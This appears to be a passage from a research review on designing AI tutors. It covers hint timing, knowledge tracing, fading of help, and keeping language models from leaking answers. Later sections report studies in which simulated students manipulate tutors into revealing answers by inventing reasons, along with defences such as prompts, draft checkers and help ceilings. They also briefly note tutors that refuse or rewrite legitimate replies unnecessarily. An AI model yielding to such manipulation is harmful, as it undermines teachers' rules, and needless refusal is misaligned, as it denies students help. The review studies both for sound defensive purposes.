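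In Cao and colleagues' study, students who got answers immediately averaged 11.24 points out of 20 on the test afterwards, and those who got hints first averaged 10.40, after adjustment for what students knew beforehand. The difference is about 0.3 SD, and chance alone would produce one at least this large about 2% of the time. Students who got hints first reported feeling more encouraged and more independent, and making more mental effort, so relying on the questionnaires would have led the researchers to recommend the version that taught less.

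The researchers tried to work out why the hints hurt. Students who felt encouraged tended to score higher, and students who often submitted three or more answers to the same task tended to score lower, perhaps because they were guessing. The estimated effects of these two factors, +0.22 and −0.19 points, nearly cancelled out, leaving almost the whole gap unexplained.

Another possible reason the hints group learned less is that it received fewer explanations, not that it received them later. When students answered correctly, those in the immediate group got an explanation of why the answer was right, while those in the hints group got praise and advice for further learning. A student who guessed right on a multiple-choice question would therefore learn the reason in the immediate group but might not in the hints group.

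A similar problem affects the trial by Fischer and colleagues (2025), which Walker and colleagues summarize. In the trial, 334 university students in Germany had 25 minutes to study economics. Some had only a textbook, some could also use a GPT-4 chatbot throughout, and some could use the chatbot only after ten minutes. Both chatbot groups outperformed the textbook group, and those with unrestricted access did best. But the students who had to wait also had less time with the chatbot, at most 15 minutes. To separate the effect of waiting from the effect of having less help, the researchers would have had to give both groups the same time with the chatbot.

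Two other trials in the review changed when help arrived and found no difference in learning:

- Singh and colleagues (2026) had 97 graduate students in a data science course write hints for fixing faulty code. One group had no AI, another could see GPT-4's hints whenever they liked, and a third could see them only after submitting their own. Both AI groups wrote better hints, and those who had to write their own first also got better at identifying errors. On the later test, the groups did not differ significantly.
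- Rai and colleagues (2026) gave 90 beginning programmers the same AI tutor, which asked guiding questions. For some students it stepped in when they seemed to be struggling, and for others it waited until they asked. Their growth in computational thinking did not differ significantly.

Neither trial shows that timing is unimportant. An experiment with 45 students in each group, like that of Rai and colleagues, can reliably detect only effects of about 0.6 SD or more, and few changes to a tutor have effects that large. An average can also hide opposite effects on beginners and advanced students, which we would expect from the expertise reversal effect. Singh's experiment is better read as another case in which AI improved students' performance while they had help, without a detectable gain in learning.

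In *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026) used a program to control when students could use a chatbot. The program used reinforcement learning, so it learned by trial and error which decisions led to better results. In the study, 105 university students in Spain did three reading tasks with program-controlled access, unlimited access or no chatbot. According to Walker and colleagues, students with program-controlled access scored higher on the final test than students with unlimited access, and judged their own answers more accurately. But they did not score significantly higher than students without a chatbot.

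This result favors withholding, though not strongly. Rotter and colleagues ran nine workshop sessions and gave everyone in a session the same condition, so one unusually able or tired group could have changed the result. They also strongly encouraged students to use the AI whenever it was available, even to copy questions into it, so students with unlimited access may have relied on it more than they otherwise would have.

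Blasco and Charisi (2025) compared forms of help with 122 high school students in Belgium and Spain. Students who got step-by-step reasoning from a chatbot did significantly better than students who got only the solution. In a separate comparison, students were more engaged with a chatbot that asked Socratic questions than with one that answered directly. They found the Socratic chatbot less helpful, but that doesn't mean they learned less from it. In a 2026 trial by Brender and colleagues, listed in AI Hub for Education's *Research Study Repository*, programming students with a Socratic tutor did worse on their tasks at first, but by the last lab session they had learned more than students whose tutor helped them improve their prompts.

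### Try first, then get an explanation

Unlike people in the fraction experiment, participants in the trial by Cao and colleagues had to submit their own answer before they could see one, so "immediate" meant immediately after an attempt. Walker and colleagues compare the immediate condition to using a general-purpose chatbot, but such a chatbot would also answer a student who hadn't tried. The trial therefore doesn't support giving answers on request. It suggests that after an honest attempt, a clear explanation can be better than another round of hints.

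The effect of withholding help also depends on what that help would have replaced. A student practicing fractions learns by working through the steps, so a chatbot that does the steps takes away the practice. Fischer's students were trying to understand a text, and making them wait for an explanation gave them nothing to practice in the meantime. Hints also vary in quality. In the Turkish trial, the tutor that withheld answers used guidance written by teachers, while Cao and colleagues had a language model write the hints.

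The trials don't show whether hints help students in the longer term. Cao et al. and Rotter et al. tested students in the same session, and difficulties that slow people down during practice sometimes help them a week later. But designers can't assume that making students wait for answers will have this benefit. Of the five trials that changed when help arrived, only Rotter et al. found that restricting access improved scores on a later test, and those students did not do significantly better than students with no chatbot.

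As a rule of thumb, an assistant should get the learner to make an attempt and then explain fully, with these adjustments:

| Learner and task | Before an attempt | After a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner learning a fixed procedure | Show one or two worked examples | Explain the mistake and show the correct step |
| Teenager or adult meeting a new concept | Set a problem they can attempt but probably not solve | Compare their attempt with the standard solution |
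| Anyone reading unfamiliar material | Answer questions as they arise | Explain at once, then ask a new question |
| Learner who can do most of the steps | Give no help | Mark the wrong step, then go down a hint ladder |
| Experienced learner | Give no help | Interrupt only for serious mistakes and review the rest later |

The advice for beginners learning a procedure has the best support, from decades of experiments on worked examples. The advice on reading relies mostly on Fischer's trial, and a better experiment could easily overturn it. The row that applies also changes as a person improves, so the assistant has to track what they can do and reduce its help accordingly.

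The nursing student is a beginner learning a procedure. The assistant could first show her a complete calculation for a different medicine and then let her try this one. If she multiplies 400 by 50, it should mark that line and let her try again. If she still can't do it, it should show her the division, explain why it works, and then give her a new patient to calculate for. This assumes the patients are imaginary. If a real child is waiting for the medicine, she should get the answer right away, have a colleague check it, and practice later.

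## Tracking what the learner can do and withdrawing help

To reduce its help at the right time, an assistant has to know when a learner has improved. Tutoring systems usually estimate this with *Bayesian knowledge tracing*, which updates the probability that a student has learned a skill after each right or wrong answer.

### Knowledge tracing

Corbett and Anderson (1992), in *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor*, tested the method on college students who were learning to write short programs in the language Lisp. They divided the first seven sections of the course into 35 rules, such as how to get the first item out of a list. Knowledge tracing treats each rule as either learned or not learned, and uses four numbers for it:

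- the prior, the chance that the student already knows the rule
- the slip rate, the chance that a student who knows the rule makes a mistake anyway
- the guess rate, the chance that a student who doesn't know the rule gets the step right
- the learning rate, the chance that a student who doesn't know the rule learns it from one attempt

Suppose the prior is 0.40, the slip rate 0.10, the guess rate 0.20 and the learning rate 0.15. If the student gets the step right, the software compares the two ways this could have happened:

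- Knew the rule and didn't slip: 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36
- Didn't know the rule and guessed: 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12
- Chance that the student knew the rule: 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75

The student may also have learned the rule from this attempt, so the software adds 15% of the remaining 0.25. The new estimate is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15, or about 0.79.

If the student gets the step wrong, the calculation is:

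- Knew the rule but slipped: 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04
- Didn't know the rule and didn't guess it: 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48
- Chance that the student knew the rule: 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.48) = 0.08

After the learning step, this becomes 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.15, or about 0.22. The new estimate is the prior for the next attempt. In this example, a second right answer in a row would raise 0.79 to 0.95, the level at which Corbett and Anderson's software counted a rule as mastered. The software kept giving students exercises until they reached 0.95 on every rule in the section.

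Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto (2000), in *Modeling Student Knowledge*, report one study of this method in which 25 students did 38 required exercises and then as many extra ones as they needed for mastery, 29 on average. Of these students, 56% scored at least 90% on the test, compared with 24% of a group that did only the required exercises. The extra practice might explain this difference even if the tracing didn't help. The comparison would have been fairer if the other group had also done 29 extra exercises, chosen at random.

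The software's estimates were good but a little too high. It predicted average scores of 94%, 89% and 86% on three tests, and the students got 88%, 81% and 81%. Corbett and colleagues concluded that some students had learned rules that worked only inside the tutor. For example, the screen listed skills with check marks beside those the student had mastered, so a student could pick whichever operation had no check mark yet. The software overestimated students most when they had a weak grasp of the facts behind the rules. In a later study, some students got extra feedback on those facts while they practiced. They needed about as many exercises to reach mastery as the others, but 90% of them scored at least 90% on the relevant test, compared with 50% of the others.

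An estimate of 0.95 therefore means that a student can probably do the step in the tutor. It doesn't show that they can do it elsewhere, or that they will still be able to in a month, since the method assumes that nobody forgets a rule.

High school classes had only 25 to 45 hours a year with the software, so it moved students on after a maximum number of problems, whether or not they had mastered the skills. At one research site in Pittsburgh, an average of only 18% of students mastered every skill in a section before moving on.

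### When the answer came from somewhere else

Knowledge tracing also assumes that students produce their own answers, which was not always true even in the 1990s. Corbett and colleagues noted that high school students helped their neighbors in the computer lab, which could be good for learning but made the estimates less valid.

An AI that gives answers makes this problem much worse. Suppose it raises the chance that a student without the skill gets a step right from 0.20 to 0.90:

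- Knew the rule and didn't slip: 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36
- Didn't know the rule but got the answer from the AI: 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54
- Chance that the student knew the rule: 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.54) = 0.40

The estimate stays at 0.40, because people with and without the skill are now equally likely to answer correctly. But software that doesn't account for the AI will still use a guess rate of 0.20. After two copied answers, it will raise the estimate to 0.95 and end the practice. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) warns that AI-written answers can mislead adaptive platforms in this way.

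Besides correcting the guess rate, a designer has to lower the learning rate, perhaps to zero, when the student has copied the answer. Otherwise the software would still add the learning step after every answer, as if copying taught as much as practice. With these numbers, its estimate would reach 0.95 after sixteen copied answers.

A tutor that provides the help itself could adjust the guess rate for how much it gave, using 0.20 when the student had no help, 0.50 after a strong hint and 0.90 after showing the whole step. A right answer after the strong hint would then raise an estimate of 0.40 to about 0.55, before the learning step. The tutor can't adjust for help from a chatbot open in another window, so it should sometimes check its estimates with a problem that students do without access to one.

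### Measuring how much help someone needs

Suppose two nursing students get a dose wrong. One corrects it as soon as the tutor asks about the concentration, and the other needs to see the whole calculation. Basic knowledge tracing would record the same mistake for both, although the first is much closer to doing the problem alone.

*Dynamic assessment* uses this difference. The assessor helps during the test and observes what the learner can do with that help, much as Vygotsky's examiner did. In one version, the assessor gives prewritten hints one at a time until the learner succeeds, and the number of hints is the score. Joseph Campione, Ann Brown and a colleague used this method to predict how much students would learn between two tests. Their measure of help needed correlated with learning at 0.60, compared with 0.45 for an ordinary test.

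Feng, Heffernan and Koedinger tried the same idea with software in *Addressing the Testing Challenge with a Web-Based E-Assessment System* (2006). Their program, ASSISTment, gave eighth graders in Massachusetts problems from old state math tests. When a student got one wrong, the program broke it into smaller questions and offered hints. The researchers then used the records of 417 students to predict their scores on the real state test:

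| Information used | Share of the variation in test scores explained |
|---|---|
| Whether first answers were right | 57% |
| Two paper practice tests | 59% |
| First answers, follow-up questions, hints, attempts and time | 66% |

The records of help clearly added information. The comparison with the paper tests is less fair because students spent about four hours on the software and two on the tests. Hints are also an imperfect measure of need. Feng and colleagues suspected that some students asked for hints instead of trying their best, which would make them look less able than they were.

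Elliott, Resing and Beckmann (2018) concluded in *Dynamic assessment* that the method had largely failed to show how to teach each child, though many psychologists had hoped it would also do this. They had hoped that an assessor would find a weakness in a child's thinking, such as poor working memory, and that training to correct it would improve the child's schoolwork. But training often improved performance on laboratory tasks without much effect in the classroom. Elliott and colleagues cite a review of 50 studies of such teaching for struggling students, few of which found that it worked.

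The psychologist Jack Fletcher argued that the best evidence for tailoring lessons to a child comes from the child's strengths and weaknesses in academic skills. A tutor should therefore record, for example, that a student needs help dividing both sides of an equation, rather than try to diagnose the student's working memory.

### Removing one step at a time

A tutor can use its estimate of what a student can do to decide which parts of a solution to stop showing. Worked examples suit beginners, but students eventually have to solve problems themselves. Alexander Renkl, Robert Atkinson and colleagues developed *faded worked examples* to make this change gradual.

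Take the equation 4(x − 3) = 20. The first example shows the full solution, and each later one leaves another step to the student, starting from the end:

| Example | Multiply out | Add 12 to both sides | Divide by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4x − 12 = 20 | 4x = 32 | x = 8 |
| 2 | 4x − 12 = 20 | 4x = 32 | Student |
| 3 | 4x − 12 = 20 | Student | Student |
| 4 | Student | Student | Student |

The numbers should change each time, or the student could just remember that x is 8. Removing the last step first lets the student finish a problem that someone else has set up well. If the first step were removed instead, a mistake in it could make the rest of the printed solution confusing.

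In 2002, Renkl, Atkinson and colleagues published three experiments that compared fading with the usual method of alternating complete examples and problems. Students who got faded examples did better on problems similar to those they had practiced. Removing steps from the end seemed to work better than removing them from the beginning. But in a later study, Renkl, Atkinson and Cornelia Große found that the order was not critical and that students learned most about the principles behind the steps they had to fill in. This suggests that a tutor should remove the step a student most needs to practice, wherever it comes in the solution.

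Students can also read a worked example without thinking about it. In 2003, Atkinson, Renkl and Mary Merrill combined fading with questions about which principle justified a step. Students who got these questions did better on both similar and less familiar problems.

A fixed series like the one in the table removes steps at the same pace for everyone. Ron Salden, Vincent Aleven and colleagues (2010) used a geometry version of the Cognitive Tutor to adapt the pace to each student. When the tutor showed a worked step, the student had to name the theorem behind it. The tutor used these explanations to estimate how well the student understood each theorem. Once the estimate for a theorem was high enough, the tutor stopped showing steps that used it and left them to the student.

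For the equation, a tutor might estimate a 0.95 chance that a student knows how to divide both sides and a 0.50 chance that they know how to multiply out brackets. It would leave the division to the student and, for now, keep showing them how to multiply out brackets.

Salden and colleagues found evidence in a laboratory experiment and a classroom experiment that students learned more from adaptive fading than from fixed fading or ordinary practice with the tutor. Both experiments were small, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Still, this is some of the most direct evidence that withdrawing help according to skill works better than withdrawing it on a schedule. A designer who copies the method today would have to make sure students write the explanations themselves, since a chatbot can name the theorem as easily as it can do the step.

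### Feedback on half the attempts

Tutors can also gradually reduce feedback. Carolee Winstein and Richard Schmidt tested this in 1990 with people who were learning to move a lever in a precise pattern. In one experiment, some people saw how accurate they had been after every attempt. Others saw it after about half of their attempts, often at first and less often later. The two groups did about equally well during practice, but the second group did better on a later test without feedback.

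Schmidt and his colleagues explained such results with the *guidance hypothesis*. Feedback helps people correct their next movement, but if they get it after every attempt, they may depend on it and pay less attention to how the movement feels. Then, when the feedback stops, they have little else to guide their corrections.

The experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from fading, because the faded group also got less feedback overall. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare the faded group with one that got the same amount of feedback spread evenly through practice. The result also may not apply to algebra. Someone moving a lever can feel the movement and learn to judge it, but a student who believes that subtracting 19.01 undoes a subtraction may have no way to notice the mistake. For problems like that, a tutor could wait until the student finishes before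 marking the work, and ask the student to check the answer by putting it back into the equation.

### A meta-analysis that found no benefit from fading

Fading seemed to help in these experiments, but a much broader review did not find the same thing. In 2017, Brian Belland and colleagues combined 144 studies of computer-based scaffolding in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The studies covered learners from primary school to adulthood working on open-ended problems. Scaffolding improved results by 0.46 SD on average, but the benefit did not depend on whether the help changed over time. The benefit also did not clearly depend on whether the software changed its help according to performance, on a fixed schedule or when the student asked.

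Much of the help that Belland and colleagues reviewed didn't fade, yet it worked about as well as the help that did. This makes it awkward to define scaffolding as help that fades, because the definition would exclude much of what they reviewed.

There are several possible explanations:

- Fading may not have been the only difference. Studies with and without fading also had different subjects, students and tests, so these could have hidden a benefit.
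- Some software may have faded badly. If a program removes help after three lessons whether or not a student is ready, the gain for quick students could cancel the loss for slow ones.
- Much of the help may not have needed fading. A prompt such as "What evidence supports your claim?" leaves the work to the student, who can ignore it once the question has become a habit.
- Fading may really matter less than its supporters think.

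The third explanation seems especially plausible. Worked steps, by contrast, do part of the task, so students can't practice the whole task until the steps are withdrawn. The same is true of an AI that writes code or solves equations. Belland's review does not show that such an AI can keep doing this indefinitely without harm, because most of the software in the review could not do students' work for them. But the review is a good reason not to spend much effort on gradually withdrawing prompts that only ask students to think.

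### Chemistry students who stayed stuck

A contingent tutor also has to give more help when a student fails. Older tutoring systems could do this with a hint ladder. Designers of language model tutors often just tell the model to do it and hope it keeps doing so over a long conversation.

Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses*, studied 1,260 sessions with a chemistry tutor at an American university. The tutor, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, was instructed to ask four set questions about planning a solution, to give increasingly specific hints after wrong or incomplete answers, and never to solve the problem. The researchers counted students as stuck after a wrong, incomplete or hesitant answer or a request for help, and as recovered if their next reply was completely correct.

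Students who had just got stuck recovered in their next message 40% of the time. The rate fell to 26% after a third stuck message in a row and 19% after a sixth or later one. For those who had asked for help, it fell from 47% to 13%.

The tutor adapted to the kind of difficulty, but often not to how long it had lasted. After one of its set questions failed, it asked another set question 299 times and a follow-up question 259 times. It directly addressed the student's error only 88 times, partly because a student who writes "I don't know" hasn't made an error to address. After a second set question, 28% of students recovered, compared with 40% when the tutor addressed the error.

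Questions worked best early on. After adjusting for the type of difficulty and the stage of the problem, Ahtisham and colleagues estimated that a set question was associated with a recovery rate 20 percentage points higher when the student first got stuck, but only 3 points higher by the fourth stuck message. The difference associated with addressing the error grew from 5 points to 12 over the same span.

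About a fifth of the sessions ended before the student reached any calculations. In these sessions, students were mostly stuck in a loop where the tutor asked which concepts they needed, they couldn't say, and it asked again. Even when they got as far as planning a strategy, 60% of their next messages were about concepts again, compared with 18% for students who got to the calculations.

These results fit Wood's rule, but they don't prove that the tutor should have switched sooner. Nobody randomly assigned its replies, and students who are still stuck after four messages probably understand less than those who recover after one. A correct next message also doesn't necessarily mean the student learned. A trial could easily test the rule.

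The researchers also compared how three tutors responded to the same 150 moments when students were stuck. In one of these moments, a student thought the average atomic mass of a mixture of two kinds of cobalt was greater than the mass of either kind. A model told only to act as a tutor set up the whole solution. A model that was also told not to give the answer replied with two questions about the equation. The chemistry tutor explained that an average must lie between the two masses, then asked how to use this to find the proportions.

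Across all 150 cases, the model told only to act as a tutor gave direct answers about half the time, while the one told to withhold them asked a question every time and never gave a partial answer. The chemistry tutor varied its replies much more. Its longer instructions probably explain much of this, but the choice of model may also have contributed, since the other two used a newer one, GPT-5.6.

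An ordinary program, instead of the language model, could count a student's consecutive failures and change the model's instructions accordingly. After one failure, the instructions might be to ask a question, after two to explain the error, and after three to show the step and give the student a similar one to try.

### Choosing the next problem

A tutor can also adapt by changing the problem. If a student finds fractions with small denominators easy, the tutor can assign harder ones without changing the available help.

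The simplest way to do this is to count correct answers. Walker and colleagues describe a 2026 trial by Oreopoulos and colleagues, who added an AI tutor to a math platform for American middle school students. The tutor produced a significant gain on the practiced material only when students had to get three questions right in a row before moving on, and it produced no significant overall gain on a later test. The three-in-a-row rule is a crude form of knowledge tracing. With the slip, guess and learning rates used above, three correct answers in a row would raise the estimated probability that a student knows the skill from as low as 0.10 to about 0.96.

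In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Chung, Zhang and colleagues tested a more elaborate approach in a five-month Python programming course at ten high schools in Taipei. All the students had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which was supposed to withhold answers until they had made a substantial effort. The researchers randomly assigned each student either a fixed series of problems, ordered from easy to hard, or problems whose difficulty an algorithm chose.

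Chung and colleagues used a language model to assess how many serious attempts a student had made and how productively the student had used the chatbot. Asking what a line of code does counted as more productive than asking for the answer. Plain knowledge tracing would not have worked here. Beginning programmers rarely get a program right on the first try, often because of a typing mistake, so knowledge tracing would have rated them as never learning anything.

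The algorithm used this to estimate where a student had started, how quickly they were learning and how good they could get in that part of the course. It kept many possible combinations of these three numbers and gave more weight to those that fit the student's latest work. Then it simulated many possible series of problems, chose the most promising one, assigned its first problem and repeated the process.

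At the end, 770 students took a written exam without digital devices. Those who had received adaptive problems scored 0.15 SD higher, enough to move a student from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. The standard error was 0.067, so the 95% confidence interval is about 0.02 to 0.28 SD. Beginners gained 0.22 SD, and students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing.

Chung and colleagues equate 0.15 SD with as much as six to nine months of schooling, assuming that students in strong school systems gain 0.20 to 0.30 SD a year. That rate comes from other tests and subjects, so it is a poor guide to how much Python these students learned. The gain itself is more convincing, since it comes from a large trial with an unassisted test, and the adaptive group needed no more class time.

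The two groups completed almost the same number of problems, but students with adaptive problems spent more time on the platform and made more attempts. In the researchers' analysis, this extra engagement accounted for essentially all of the gain. They caution that engagement was not randomly assigned, so something else could have raised both effort and scores. Both groups may also have been unusually motivated. The Hechinger Report notes that the students had volunteered and that the course led to a certificate they could use in college applications.

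The trial doesn't show whether the algorithm needed to be so complicated, because it compared the algorithm only with a fixed series of problems. A simpler rule, such as one based on three correct answers in a row, might have worked as well. The trial also tested adaptive problems rather than fading, since both groups could use the chatbot throughout the course. To test whether an AI tutor should withdraw help, researchers would have to give all students the same problems and reduce the chatbot's help for only some of them as their skill grew.

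## Making a language model hold back the answer

A tutor that explains only after a student has made an honest attempt must withhold the answer until then. Older tutoring systems did this reliably because they could show only the hints that someone had written for them. A language model writes each reply itself, and its training favors answering. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) gives two reasons for this. Much of the text models learn from consists of questions followed by answers. Developers then train the models to write replies that seem helpful immediately, which discourages them from asking questions that help the student only several messages later.

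Students also push for answers. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation in which a chatbot for university students kept asking guiding questions until the student demanded the answer, then gave it. A student might worry about seeming rude to a human tutor, but has little reason to worry about that when pressing a chatbot. Researchers call it an *answer leak* when a tutor reveals a solution it should have held back.

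### Telling the model not to

The simplest way to keep a model from revealing answers is a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the developer gives the model before the student's first message. AI companies train their models to put these instructions ahead of the user's requests. OpenAI gives the example of a math tutor told not to give away answers and a user who begs for the solution to x² + 2x + 1 = 0. One reply gives the answer, x = −1. In the reply OpenAI prefers, the model rewrites the equation as (x + 1)(x + 1) = 0 and asks what value of x makes this zero. This reply follows the instructions, but it also does the factoring, which may be the step the student most needed to practice.

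*EduGuard* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such prompts fail. Its test has 600 questions about introductory programming, including some that ask outright for finished code. Two models got the same strict prompt and replied once to each question. Where the course rules limited how much help to give, GPT-4o-mini leaked 22.7% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, leaked 25.4%.

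The students in that test could not keep asking for the answer. In *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026) tested tutors with simulated students who kept asking over many messages. Inventing a reason why seeing the answer would help worked better than pleading. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave away the answer in 6% of conversations when students bluntly demanded it, but in 71% when they invented such a reason.

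Zhao and colleagues then trained a model to extract answers. Qwen2.5-32B leaked the answer to this model in 70% of conversations and the larger Qwen2.5-72B did so in 80%, but OpenAI's GPT-5 did so in only 4.58%. GPT-5 could still give very revealing hints. In one case it narrowed the answer to a whole number between 9 and 11, which the researchers did not count as a leak.

A system prompt may be enough to stop most recent models from stating the answer, but it can also make them too rigid. When GPT-5.6 was instructed to withhold answers, it replied to every stuck chemistry student with a question.

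### Giving the model a teacher's notes

A teacher can add the solution to the prompt, along with common errors and a hint for each. The model then doesn't have to solve the problem itself, and it can respond to a common error with a hint the teacher prepared. The tutor that withheld answers in the Turkish high school trial worked this way.

*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) presents a conversation as an example of good tutoring, although the tutor gives the student a wrong answer. In the problem, someone wants to square a number on a calculator but presses the square root key by mistake and gets 9. The student has to work out what the result should have been. The number was 81, so the correct answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor, which had no solution to consult, told the student that the answer was 81, said it wasn't giving the answer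 away, and then praised the student for agreeing.

Notes take teachers time to write, and they give the model an answer it can leak. Zhao and colleagues gave all their tutors the answer and told them never to reveal it, so their leak rates apply directly to this method. Course materials can cause the same problem. When Hossain and colleagues gave Llama relevant materials without rules about how much to help, it leaked 31.2% of the time, and adding the rules reduced this to 19.1%.

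### Checking each draft

A developer can also have a second program inspect each draft before the student sees it. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, one model writes a reply, another judges whether it reveals the answer, and a third rewrites it if it does. They compared this with a simpler change, in which the tutor wrote down how it would guide the student before replying. The table shows how often each tutor revealed the answer to the model trained to extract answers.

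| Tutor model | Prompt only | Plans before replying | Second program checks drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 3% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82% | 38% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 3% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80% | 8% | 8% |

For every model, planning first did at least as well as checking, and it needs only one model, so a developer should probably try it before checking. Neither method helped the smallest Qwen model enough, perhaps because it was too weak to plan a good hint or rewrite a bad one. On programming tasks, planning reduced that model's leak rate only from 88% to 41%. Tutors on these tasks often gave out code piece by piece until it formed a complete program.

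Before it writes anything, Hossain and colleagues' system, EduGuard, classifies the request and chooses whether to explain, give a hint, help find a bug, correct a misunderstanding or refuse. Llama then drafts a reply using course materials, and the system checks the draft for leaks and unsupported claims. If the draft fails, Llama tries once more. If the second draft also fails, the student gets a refusal with some guidance.

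EduGuard leaked 9.8% of the time, compared with 25.4% for the same model with only a strict prompt. Without the step that chooses the kind of help, EduGuard's rate rose to 27.0%. The comparison somewhat favors EduGuard, because it receives the same rules about allowed help that the researchers used to count leaks. EduGuard also unnecessarily refused or rewrote 9.7% of its replies.

### A leak that never states the answer

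Automatic checks can miss a reply that gives away the reasoning but not the final number. For instance, Zhao and colleagues' check searches each reply for the digits of the answer and sends only the replies that contain them to a judge.

Suppose the nursing student knows that the child needs 400 milligrams and that the bottle contains 250 milligrams in every 5 milliliters. She writes, "I don't know what to do next. Can you just tell me how many milliliters?" The tutor replies, "I can't give you the answer, but there are 50 milligrams in each milliliter, so divide 400 by 50. What do you get?" She uses a calculator and writes, "8." The tutor says, "Great, you worked it out yourself!"

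The tutor never wrote the number 8 before she did, so a search for it in the tutor's earlier replies would find nothing. But she was supposed to practice setting up the calculation, and the tutor left her only the arithmetic, which she could do on a calculator. A better first reply would be, "You know how many milligrams the child needs. What does the label tell you about how much medicine is in one milliliter?" She would still have to find the concentration and decide what to do with it.

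To catch the first reply, a developer has to specify which step the student is practicing and have the checker reject replies that do that step for her. Macina and colleagues use a similar rule when they train tutors. They count it as a leak if the tutor leaves the student only trivial work. The checker also needs a count of the student's failed attempts, or it will block the explanation she eventually needs.

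### A supervisor with four pass conditions

*Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, August 2026) describes a more elaborate system for two university courses on data structures. Before each reply, an ordinary program caps the tutor's help at one of eight levels. At the lowest level, the tutor only encourages the student. At higher levels, it can ask a leading question, describe the approach in words or work through a different problem. At the top level, it shows the full solution.

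The program sets the ceiling mostly from records of what the student has mastered. It never reads the student's messages, so pleading can't change the ceiling. A language model then writes the reply, a second program removes any solution code, and another model, which doesn't see the student's message either, checks replies that seem risky. If it flags a reply, the tutor rewrites it once.

Pisan required the system to meet four conditions:

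- No complete solution in the programming language C++ reaches a student who is trying to extract one.
- The checker asks for rewrites of at most 5% of replies to honest requests for help, and the system blocks none of them.
- At least 95% of replies stay within the ceiling when students push for answers.
- Nobody passes one of the system's tests by manipulating the model or because the grading fails.

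The second condition is there because students who get too many refusals may go back to an ordinary chatbot.

The first test went badly. The checker wanted to rewrite 43% of replies to honest requests, and only 54% of replies to pushy students seemed to stay within the ceiling. Pisan fixed the faults, tested again and found subtler ones, a progression that the paper calls the "over-help ladder":

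1. The model that scored the replies hadn't seen the course materials, so it rejected legitimate citations. About 77% of replies had really stayed within the ceiling.
2. The tutor gave fragments of code to students who demanded a solution.
3. The ceiling was too low for students who had written faulty code and needed help finding the problem.
4. The tutor invented citations because its instructions pressed it to cite course materials.
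5. The tutor named the exact bug in words, which left the student nothing to find.

Pisan could find these causes because the checking models had to give a reason for each rejection. Only the code fragments and the named bugs were cases of too much help, so the name "over-help ladder" fits only part of the list.

In the final run, the checker rewrote none of the replies to honest requests, and every reply stayed within the ceiling. But each run had only about two dozen messages from scripted students, and Pisan had used the same scripts to find the faults. Even with 24 new messages, a perfect score would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 12%. The system is also stricter than Wood's rule, because the tutor can't show a full solution unless the instructor allows it, however long a student has been stuck.

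### Training on tutoring conversations

*Fine-tuning* changes the model itself by training it further on examples. The best-known model fine-tuned for teaching is Google's LearnLM. Google first paid people to pose as students, but these conversations were too noisy to train on, according to *TeachLM* (Perczel, Chow and Demszky, 2025). Google then used artificial conversations that education experts had helped design.

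*LearnLM* (2024) describes how Google trained a later version. The team had decided that no single way of teaching suits every age, subject and culture, so it trained the model to follow whatever teaching instructions a developer gives it. The training had three parts:

- The model learned to imitate sample conversations, each of which began with a system prompt describing the teaching in it.
- People judged how well different replies followed such prompts, and a second model, called a *reward model*, learned to predict their judgments.
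- LearnLM used reinforcement learning to produce replies that the reward model scored highly.

Reinforcement learning helped much more than imitation. Google mixed the teaching data into the general training of its Gemini models so that LearnLM wouldn't lose other abilities. By May 2025, Google had built LearnLM's teaching abilities into Gemini 2.5.

Training a model only to imitate good tutoring can make it give away answers more often. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on conversations that other models had judged to be good tutoring, its leak rate rose from 29.3% to 36.0%, and its score on a test of grade-school math fell from 86.8% to 79.5%. Developers also have to repeat fine-tuning whenever they want to switch to a better model, so the LearnLM team expected most developers of educational products to keep relying on prompts.

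### Rewarding a simulated student's success

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B by letting it practice on a simulated student, another language model that could solve about a quarter of the math problems alone. After each conversation, the student tried the same problem eight more times. Other models judged whether the tutor had leaked the answer or tutored badly in other ways, such as by talking too much. The main part of the tutor's reward was

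share of attempts the student got right − λ × (1 if a judge rejected the conversation, otherwise 0)

where λ is a penalty that the researchers chose. Suppose the student always succeeds after the tutor states the answer, and succeeds half the time after good guidance. With λ = 0, telling earns 1 and guiding earns 0.5, so the tutor learns to tell. With λ = 0.75, telling earns only 0.25 and guiding still earns 0.5.

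The results show the same trade-off:

| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| After training, λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| After training, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| After training, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 33.1 points | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 points | 0.9% |

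Each training run cost only about $400 in computing, though setting one up takes far more expertise than writing a prompt. LearnLM hardly ever gave away the answer, but the student barely improved. It's hard to say which tutor taught best, because the student could still see the whole conversation when it tried the problem again and could copy the answer if the tutor had stated it.

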